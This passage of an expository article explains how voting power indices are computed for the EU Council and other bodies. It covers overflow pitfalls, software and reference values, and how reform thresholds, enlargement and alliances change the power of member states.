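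Factorials are a more common trap. The largest factorial that fits into a 64-bit integer is 20!. In many languages 21! silently becomes a different number (−4,249,290,049,419,214,848 in signed integers), and 27! is about 200 million times larger than 21!. For 27 members, even the smallest product in the Shapley–Shubik formula, 13! × 13!, is too large. The coalition counts never cause this problem, since none exceeds 134,217,728. A program can avoid large factorials altogether, because

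s! (n − s − 1)! / n! = 1 / (n × C(n − 1, s))

and for 27 members the largest denominator on the right is only 27 × 10,400,600 = 280,816,200.

In bodies of 64 or more members, coalition counts can overflow a 64-bit integer. The parity test misses this because the error is a multiple of 2⁶⁴, which is even. The overflow can be detected by adding up all the coalitions, since the total comes out as 0 instead of 2ⁿ.

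Counting modulo several primes, as Kurz does, solves the problem if the product of the primes exceeds every count. Kurz uses three primes whose product is just under 2¹⁸⁹, which is enough for 188 members. Each prime is small enough that the sum of two remainders fits into 64 bits. A body of 1,000 members would need 16 primes of this size. With too few primes, the reconstructed numbers are wrong without any warning. For example, counting the 32 coalitions of the body of five modulo 3 and 5 would give 2.

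### Which Banzhaf index?

Two correct programs can also give different values for the "Banzhaf index", because some report the absolute index and others the normalised one. If the values for all members add up to 1, they are almost certainly normalised.

*POWIC* (2011), the documentation of a program by Takeaki Uno, defines the Banzhaf index as the probability that a random coalition containing the member wins. By that definition, A in the body of five has 12/16 instead of 11/16. Staudacher and colleagues list the same quantity as the Nevison index. It is easy to recognise because a null player gets more than zero. For example, Luxembourg, a null player in the Council of 1958 when a Commission proposal was required, would have 7/32.

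The Python package *powerindices* computes the Banzhaf, Shapley–Shubik and Coleman–Shapley indices. The Coleman–Shapley values add up to the decisiveness index, which is the share of all coalitions that win. For the Council, they should add up to 0.132.

### Values to reproduce

Three small bodies test different parts of a program. The body of five has coalitions that exactly meet the quota, so it exposes a program that uses "more than" where it should use "at least". In Leech's body of six, the members with 4 and 3 votes have equal power, so a program should give them the same value. The UN Security Council tests whether a program can combine rules.

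| Body | Winning coalitions | Swings | Shapley–Shubik indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| [6; 4, 3, 1, 1, 1] | 13 | 11, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 9/20, 1/5, then 7/60 each |
| [9; 6, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1] | 32 | 22, 10, 10, 6, 2, 2 | 13/30, 1/5, 1/5, 1/10, 1/30, 1/30 |
| UN Security Council | 848 | 848 for each permanent member, 84 for each other member | 8,841/45,045 and 84/45,045 |

The documentation of the University of Kiel's *Power Index Calculator* describes the Security Council's voting rule in two ways. The first sets a single quota of 39 and gives each of the five permanent members 7 votes and each of the other ten 1 vote. The second has two separate conditions: nine members must be in favour, and so must all five permanent members. Calculations with either version must give the results in the table.

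For the Council of 27, Petróczy and Csató provide a full set of Shapley–Shubik indices:

| State | Index | State | Index | State | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 17.87% | Czechia | 2.44% | Ireland | 1.56% |
| France | 13.60% | Sweden | 2.43% | Croatia | 1.37% |
| Italy | 11.69% | Portugal | 2.41% | Lithuania | 1.19% |
| Spain | 9.15% | Hungary | 2.31% | Slovenia | 1.08% |
| Poland | 6.84% | Austria | 2.19% | Latvia | 1.05% |
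| Romania | 3.83% | Bulgaria | 1.85% | Estonia | 0.96% |
| Netherlands | 3.61% | Denmark | 1.70% | Cyprus | 0.89% |
| Belgium | 2.62% | Finland | 1.64% | Luxembourg | 0.85% |
| Greece | 2.45% | Slovakia | 1.62% | Malta | 0.83% |

The printed values add up to 100.03%, which is within rounding error. They use the 2022 populations in units of 10,000 and leave out the blocking-minority rule. A program that includes the rule should give 17.66% for Germany and 0.86% for Malta. The decisiveness index is 13.2% with or without the rule. Petróczy and Csató also give the index for other thresholds, such as 14.2% when a decision needs 15 states with 64% of the population, and 8.4% when it needs 17 states with 60%. A program that also matches these values is unlikely to have the right answer by luck.

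Rounding makes the exact quota slightly uncertain. Dividing the official population threshold by 10,000 gives 29,090, while 65% of the rounded total, rounded up, is 29,089. The choice between them should affect at most the last printed digit.

### Programs compared

The Council's rule combines conditions with "and" and "or", and this limits the choice of software more than the number of members does.

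| Program | Method | Rules it accepts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Dynamic programming in C++ | One quota and one list of weights | The quota must exceed half the total weight |
| *powerindices* | Exact count in Python | Weighted voting games | Only three indices |
| *power_bdd* | Binary decision diagrams in Python | Weighted games joined by "and" and "or" | Speed |
| *Power Index Calculator* | Binary decision diagrams in C++ | Weighted games joined by "and" and "or" | Memory |
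| Warwick calculators | Direct enumeration, generating functions and bell-curve approximations | One quota and one list of weights | Depends on the method |

The Warwick calculators are Leech's own programs, which the University of Warwick hosts online. Users choose the method. According to Leech's lecture notes, only the generating function method needs whole-number weights.

EPIC is the most thorough of these programs for a single weighted game. It computes twelve indices, reads weights from a spreadsheet file, converts fractional weights to whole numbers and divides out common factors. It cannot represent the Council's double majority, but it can check the population condition alone.

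In *power_bdd*, the whole Council rule takes four lines, where `w` is the list of populations in units of 10,000:

```
population = BDD(WeightedGame(29089, w))
states15   = BDD(WeightedGame(15, [1] * 27))
states24   = BDD(WeightedGame(24, [1] * 27))
council    = population & states15 | states24
```

Python evaluates "and" (`&`) before "or" (`|`), so the last line needs no brackets. If that line works as intended, Malta has exactly 21 more swings with `states24` than without it.

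According to the package's documentation, the worst-case size of a combined diagram is the number of members times the product of all the quotas, or about 283 million for the Council. This bound is no reason to avoid the package, since Bolus's diagram for the same rule has 4,134 nodes. Also according to the documentation, the author's Java version is 10 to 100 times faster.

The Kiel program prints the number of nodes before it computes the indices. For a large calculation, its documentation recommends starting with the Holler–Packel index, which needs less memory, and checking the node count before deciding whether to continue.

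EPIC is the only one of these programs with published timings. Staudacher and colleagues measured them on a 4.2 GHz processor with 8 GB of memory. The first test used a body of 150 members with 71,901 total votes and a quota of 35,951.

| Index | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.14 seconds | 9 MB |
| Shapley–Shubik | 19.8 seconds | 347 MB |
| Johnston | 99 minutes | 636 MB |

The Johnston index divides the credit for each winning coalition among the members it cannot lose, so the program also has to count those members. The Shapley–Shubik index took about 140 times as long to compute as the Banzhaf index, close to the factor of 150 expected from sorting coalitions by size. At the same rate, the population condition for 27 states would take about 0.3 seconds.

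Staudacher and colleagues then fixed the quota at 100,000 out of 199,999 votes and looked for the largest body that EPIC could handle within an hour. Computing the Banzhaf indices of 2,000 members, the largest number they tried, took 33 seconds. For the Shapley–Shubik index, the limit was 600 members, which took 35 minutes and about 8.2 GB of memory, roughly all the computer had.

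## What repeated exact calculation has shown about the Council

One exact count for the Council takes seconds, but most questions about reform need many counts. Petróczy and Csató compared 300 voting rules. Enumerating the coalitions separately for each rule would mean checking about 40 billion coalitions. A fast program would take about two minutes to do this, and a program a hundred times slower would take more than three hours. Kovács and colleagues computed two indices for 21 voting bodies: Unions of 27, 33 and 36 states, each without alliances and with six different ones. Searching for weights that produce a chosen distribution of power takes far more counts.

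### Nice against the Constitution

The draft constitution of 2003 would have replaced the Nice rule with one requiring a majority of states that together represent at least 60% of the population. Felsenthal and Machover counted the winning coalitions under both rules.

| Members | Rule | Winning coalitions | Share of all coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Nice | 1,203,735 | 3.6% |
| 25 | Draft constitution | 7,534,069 | 22.5% |
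| 27 | Nice | 2,718,745 | 2.0% |
| 27 | Draft constitution | 29,383,163 | 21.9% |

If every state decided its vote by coin flip, one proposal in 49 would pass in the Council of 27 under Nice, and more than one in five under the draft. Baldwin and Widgren calculated that the share of proposals that would pass fell from 21.9% with the original six members to 7.8% with 15.

Hosli, Plechanovová and Kaniovski (2018), in *Vote Probabilities, Thresholds and Actor Preferences*, later counted 2,718,738 winning coalitions for the Nice rule with 27 members, seven fewer than Felsenthal and Machover. Both numbers are right, because Felsenthal and Machover used populations for 2003, when Spain had 40.7 million people, and Hosli and her co-authors used those for 2012, when it had 46.2 million. With the later figures, Germany, Spain and either France or the United Kingdom could block a proposal, while with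 the earlier figures the three usually also needed a very small state.

The draft's effect on a state's power depends on how power is measured. The next table gives three of the measures Felsenthal and Machover used for the Council of 27. Blocking power, which the sociologist James Coleman proposed, is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the state left.

| State | Banzhaf, Nice | Banzhaf, draft | Normalised, Nice | Normalised, draft | Blocking, Nice | Blocking, draft |
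|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.033 | 0.302 | 7.8% | 12.8% | 81% | 69% |
| Poland | 0.031 | 0.149 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 77% | 34% |
| Czechia | 0.015 | 0.063 | 3.7% | 2.7% | 38% | 14% |
| Malta | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 10% | 8% |

Under the draft considered in December 2003, Poland's Banzhaf index would have risen almost fivefold, because there would have been nearly eleven times as many winning coalitions. Its normalised index, or share of the total, would have fallen by 15%, and its blocking power by more than half. Seventeen of the 27 states, from Spain down to Lithuania, would have had a smaller normalised index. Felsenthal and Machover report that ministers care most about blocking, since failing to stop an unpopular law does them more harm at home than failing to pass a good one. Spain and Poland prevented agreement on the draft that month, although the middle-sized states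 stood to lose more.

Bilbao, Algaba and Fernández (2007) also compared the Nice rule with the constitution's, using generating functions, and extended the analysis to the power of individual citizens.

In 2004 governments raised the thresholds to 55% of the states and 65% of the population, which are the present ones. In *Pandora's (Ballot) Box* (2007), published on VoxEU, Baldwin and Widgren calculated that this cut the share of winning coalitions from 21.9% to 12.9%. It also reduced the largest states' gains much more than anyone else's, which they think helped to win unanimous agreement. (The paper gives 2.8% for the Nice rule, but its own count of 2.7 million coalitions out of 134 million makes 2.0%.)

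Exact calculations also showed that lowering the Nice rule's vote threshold from 74% to two thirds and its population threshold to one half would have raised the share of winning coalitions to 7.4%. No state's normalised Banzhaf index would have changed by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### Three hundred possible rules

The 300 rules of Petróczy and Csató combine population thresholds of 51% to 80% with requirements of 11 to 20 states. Decisiveness (the share of coalitions that win) falls below its present 13.2% whenever the population threshold is above 68% or the rule requires 17 states or more, whatever the other threshold is.

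In September 2023 a Franco-German working group proposed setting both thresholds at 60%. According to Petróczy and Csató, the group did not examine the effects. Sixty percent of 27 states is 16.2, so the rule would require 17 states, and decisiveness would drop to 8.4%. The 2007 paper on VoxEU had already given 8.5% for the same thresholds. The proposal would also move power towards small states. Inequality between the members, measured by the sum of their squared indices on a scale from 0 to 1, would fall by more than two thirds.

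Other combinations barely change the distribution of power, and some make decisions easier. The table lists the five rules with the smallest maximum losses in Petróczy and Csató's results, from most to least decisive.

| Rule | Decisiveness | State that loses most, and the share of its power that it loses |
|---|---|---|
| 13 states with 57% of the population | 30.1% | Germany, 3.20% |
| 14 states with 61% | 20.8% | Spain, 1.98% |
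| 15 states with 64% | 14.2% | Poland, 2.54% |
| 16 states with 67% | 8.8% | Romania, 3.21% |
| 17 states with 72% | 4.2% | Austria, 3.19% |

Lowering both thresholds together changes the power indices little because the two effects largely offset each other. A lower population threshold reduces the power of large states, and a lower required number of states reduces the power of small ones. With thresholds of 61% of the population and 14 states, no index rises or falls by more than 3.5%. With 57% and 13 states, no index changes by more than 5.5%, but a law could pass against the votes of most member states, since 13 is less than half of 27.

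These figures leave out the blocking-minority rule. As calculated earlier, this omission makes the smallest states' results for the combination of 61% and 14 states about 2.5% too favourable, an error larger than the 1.98% given as that combination's largest loss. The combination is probably still among the mildest reforms, but it is uncertain which of the five has the smallest maximum loss.

Petróczy and Csató also looked for rules that would attract support. Among the rules more decisive than the present one, none gives more power to a majority of states that also holds most of the population. Small adjustments can still matter in a negotiation. Seven states gain power if the rule requires 14 states and 63% of the population, and twelve gain if it requires 14 states and 62%.

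The power of Romania and the Netherlands, each with about 4% of the population, changes little from one rule to another. Baldwin and Widgren found the same for the Netherlands with the Banzhaf index. One state in 27 is 3.7% of the membership, so a state with about 4% of the population has nearly the same weight in the membership and population conditions and gains little when either becomes more important.

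Poland's index follows a less regular pattern. With 15 states required, it rises, levels off, rises again and then falls as the population threshold increases. Petróczy and Csató suspect that the population gaps between large states cause this. Poland has 8.4% of the population, while the next larger and next smaller states have 10.6% and 4.2%, so a coalition that loses Poland can rarely replace it with a state of similar size.

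### Members joining and leaving

When the membership changes, the written thresholds stay the same, but the share of states required changes, because 55% of the states has to be rounded up to a whole number.

| Members | States needed | Actual share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, before Brexit | 16 | 57.1% | |
| 27, today | 15 | 55.6% | Brexit mainly helped the large states |
| 26, after another exit | 15 | 57.7% | Small states would gain |
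| 33, with the Western Balkans | 19 | 57.6% | Small states would gain |
| 36, also with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia | 20 | 55.6% | All present members would lose some of their share |

Petróczy and Csató list eight studies that found Brexit favoured the large states, and one that found the opposite for a further exit. Most of this difference comes from rounding the required number of states up to a whole number. Small members get nearly all their power from counting towards that number, so they benefit when rounding raises the share of states required.

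Kovács and colleagues studied the two enlargements. Serbia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Albania, North Macedonia, Kosovo and Montenegro would add only 3.9% to the population but raise the number of states needed by four. Together they would have 12.0% of the normalised Banzhaf power and 7.2% of the Shapley–Shubik power. The largest present members would lose the most power. The smallest would gain power despite sharing it with six more states, an effect known as the paradox of new members. Montenegro, about as small as Malta, would have a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.87%, compared with Malta's 0.83% today.

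The two indices differ slightly on where the gains begin. Latvia and Slovenia gain a little on the Banzhaf index but do not change on the Shapley–Shubik index. The study gives Latvia's gain as 2 percentage points, which must mean 0.02 percentage points, since Latvia's index is only 1.90%.

If Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia also joined, the population would be 14.5% larger than today. Ukraine would rank fifth, ahead of Poland, with a Shapley–Shubik index of 6.78%, and Germany's index would fall from 18.14% to 15.62%. Kovács and colleagues conclude that the largest states would lose the most, which is true in percentage points. But Germany would lose 14% of its present power, about the average for the 27 present members, while Malta would lose about 24%. Malta's proportional loss is also larger on the Banzhaf index, at about 19% against Germany's 17%.

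### From power back to weights

Designers of a voting rule often start with a desired distribution of power and look for a rule that produces it. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (2012) defines this inverse problem for the Banzhaf index as finding the weights and quota whose normalised indices come closest to a target share for each member. Any method that tries different weights must recompute the indices for each attempt.

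Felsenthal and Machover chose their target so that every EU citizen would have the same indirect influence. If all citizens vote by coin flip, the chance that one of them decides a national vote is inversely proportional to the square root of the population. A state's Banzhaf index should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population. They tested a rule with weights equal to these square roots and a quota of 60%. No state's share of power differed from its target by more than 1.2%, compared with maximum deviations of 78% under Nice and 118% under the draft constitution. A good solution can thus be easy to find when the target is smooth and there are many members.

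For other targets, Leech's method computes the indices for trial weights, corrects the weights of members with too much or too little power, and repeats this until the indices are close enough to the targets. It works well in practice unless the body is small, but it cannot show that no better rule exists.

*On the inverse power index problem* (Kurz, 2012) gives two methods for finding the voting rule whose distribution of power is closest to a target. The first checks every possible weighted voting game. There are 117 with five members, 1,111 with six, 2,730,164 with eight and 989,913,344 with nine, not counting those that differ only in the members' names. This method becomes impractical soon after nine members. The second turns the problem into an optimisation with one yes-or-no variable for each coalition, for whether it wins or loses. A solver then looks for the valid rule closest to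 the target. Kurz's calculations with this method go up to 16 members. For 27, the solver would need 134 million variables.

No voting rule can produce certain distributions of power, such as 75% for one member, 25% for another and none for everyone else. With only two members, either one has all the power or each has half. A third member allows a slightly closer match. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] has Shapley–Shubik indices of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and its deviations from the target add up to 1/3. Kurz showed by computer that no rule for up to 15 members does better. *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (Kurz 2014) extended the exact method to many other indices.

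*Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?* (2020) reports weighted voting games that come within 0.00001 of the Council's present distribution of power on either index, though nobody has solved the inverse problem exactly for that distribution. A single list of weights with one quota can therefore give the states almost exactly the power they have now. It cannot reproduce the voting rule itself, which needs at least seven weighted games joined by "and", so two bodies can have practically the same power indices and still differ in which coalitions win.

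### The coin-flip assumption

Critics object that these exact calculations rest on an unrealistic model of voting. The model treats each state's vote as a coin flip, so unanimous rejection by the 27 states is as likely as unanimous acceptance, although the Commission would hardly put forward a proposal that every state opposes. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 that power indices ignore preferences and institutions, and so overstate the power of states with extreme views and understate that of states in the centre. Max Albert argued that the theory of voting power makes no testable predictions and should not count as political science.

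Kleinowski (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, built a model to address part of this criticism. It assumes that the Commission drafts proposals that at least 55% of the states will support and no more than two of the large states will oppose. The count excludes all other votes.

His evidence for the two assumptions is uneven. Among 105 proposals that the Commission withdrew or that stalled, he found only seven that most states were unwilling to support. Three of these concerned the legal basis and four the status of Gibraltar. For the second, he found that the Council adopted no qualified-majority decision against three large states between July 2009 and February 2022. But three large states can nearly always block a proposal, so the records of adopted decisions would look the same even if three large states often opposed proposals.

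The model removes only 886 of the 17,732,348 winning coalitions. With the 2022 populations, these are the coalitions that pass a proposal although three of the five largest states vote no. The three are Italy, Spain and Poland in 843 of them, and France, Spain and Poland in 35. The other eight win only because of the blocking-minority rule. Kleinowski reports that no state's normalised Banzhaf index changes by more than 1.35%.

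Measures that depend on losing coalitions change a lot. Coleman's index of the power to initiate, the share of losing coalitions that a member can turn into winning ones, becomes much higher for the seven largest states. The model leaves only 32.8 million possible votes, of which 17.7 million pass, so decisiveness rises from 13.2% to 54%.

Kleinowski also counted the smallest groups that can block a proposal, which interest negotiators more than power indices do. His model has 331 minimal blocking groups of four states, and Germany is in 324 of them. Poland, which ranks fifth on both power indices, is in only one, because the model never lets three large states oppose the same proposal.

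Hosli and colleagues changed the probabilities instead. They first kept the votes independent but made a yes more likely than a no.

| Chance that each state votes yes | Proposal passes, Nice, 27 members | Proposal passes, present rule, 28 members |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 14% |
| 60% | 12% | 37% |
| 70% | 38% | 65% |
| 80% | 75% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Before 2004, states voted yes about 98% of the time in formal votes. At that rate the two rules hardly differ, although proposals always pass more easily under the present one.

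They then made the votes depend on ideology. A full model for 27 states would need a correlation for each of the 351 pairs of states and a probability for each of the 134 million coalitions. To avoid this, they sorted the states into five blocs by the left–right position of the prime minister's party between 2009 and 2014, and assumed that each bloc votes as one, which leaves 32 coalitions. If yes and no are equally likely, the correlation between blocs raises the chance of a decision by 14 percentage points under the Nice rule and 9 under the present rule.

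Grouping the states into blocs has at least as large an effect as ideology. With the published blocs, 6 of the 32 possible coalitions win under Nice and 10 under the present rule. Even without ideology, grouping therefore raises the chance of a decision from 2% to 19% under Nice and from 13% to 31% under the present rule. Grouping saves computation, but the results mostly measure the effect of voting in blocs.

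Defenders of power indices reply that the indices are meant to describe the voting rule, not the politics. Governments choose a rule for decades, without knowing which issues will come up or who will be in office. The ideological blocs show the problem with including politics in the calculation. They describe governments that have since left office, and one bloc consisted of Czechia and the United Kingdom, which has left the EU. Kleinowski accepts this defence for comparing rules, but thinks the standard model is too crude for the Council because it ignores the Commission.

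The reply is good, but it limits what the numbers can be used for. Baldwin and Widgren call the level of decisiveness "almost entirely useless" and rely only on changes in it. Even the size of a change depends on the coin-flip assumption, as the table above shows. Felsenthal and Machover went further and warned that the Nice rule would probably immobilise the Council, but studies cited by Hosli and colleagues found that the general pace of decisions did not slow significantly after the 2004 enlargement. Even an exact power index cannot support such a forecast if it is computed from the rule alone.

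### Where the two indices disagree

The Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices usually move in the same direction when the voting rules or membership change. Both show that a higher population threshold helps large states, a higher state threshold helps small ones, and enlargement to 33 members shifts power from the largest states to the smallest.

Power indices can differ on who is strongest when states form alliances. Kovács and colleagues treated each alliance as a single member with its members' combined population and number of states. The table compares each alliance's normalised Banzhaf index with the sum of its members' separate indices. The Weimar Triangle consists of France, Germany and Poland, and the Visegrád Group of Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. The Nordic group here is Denmark, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states.

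| Alliance | Banzhaf, separately | Banzhaf, together | Shapley–Shubik, separately | Shapley–Shubik, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | 22.29% | 18.35% | 31.74% | 41.09% |
| Weimar Triangle | 28.50% | 21.74% | 38.38% | 49.60% |
| Visegrád Group | 14.33% | 14.93% | 13.02% | 14.36% |
| Nordic group | 13.42% | 14.95% | 9.00% | 10.72% |

The Visegrád Group ranks above Germany on the Banzhaf index and below it on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Nordic group ranks first on the Banzhaf index but fourth on the Shapley–Shubik index, behind Germany, France and Italy. The two indices cannot rank single states in opposite orders, because a larger state can always replace a smaller one in a winning coalition. An alliance of six small states contributes six of the required 15 states but only about 6% of the population, so neither it nor Germany can always replace the other. The Banzhaf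 index counts mostly middle-sized coalitions, which often have too few states. The Shapley–Shubik index gives more weight to large coalitions, which usually have enough states but may have too little population.

When France and Germany act together, they seem to lose power on one index and gain a great deal on the other. The loss comes from the normalisation. When two members merge, their joint absolute Banzhaf index always equals the sum of their separate ones. In the body of five from the first section, for example, A has 11/16 and B has 5/16, and together they are a dictator with an index of 1. The Franco-German share falls only because the combined index of the other 25 states rises by more than a quarter.

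The indices also lead to different standards of fairness. The Banzhaf index is usually compared with the square root of the population. Petróczy and Csató compare the Shapley–Shubik index with the population itself, based on a model in which citizens' preferences are similar within a country and independent between countries. In the results of Kovács and colleagues, Germany has 12.2% of the Banzhaf power and a square-root share of about 10%, so it has about a fifth too much power. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 18.1% and its population share is 18.8%, so by that standard it has slightly too little. Poland has too little power by both standards, and Malta too much.
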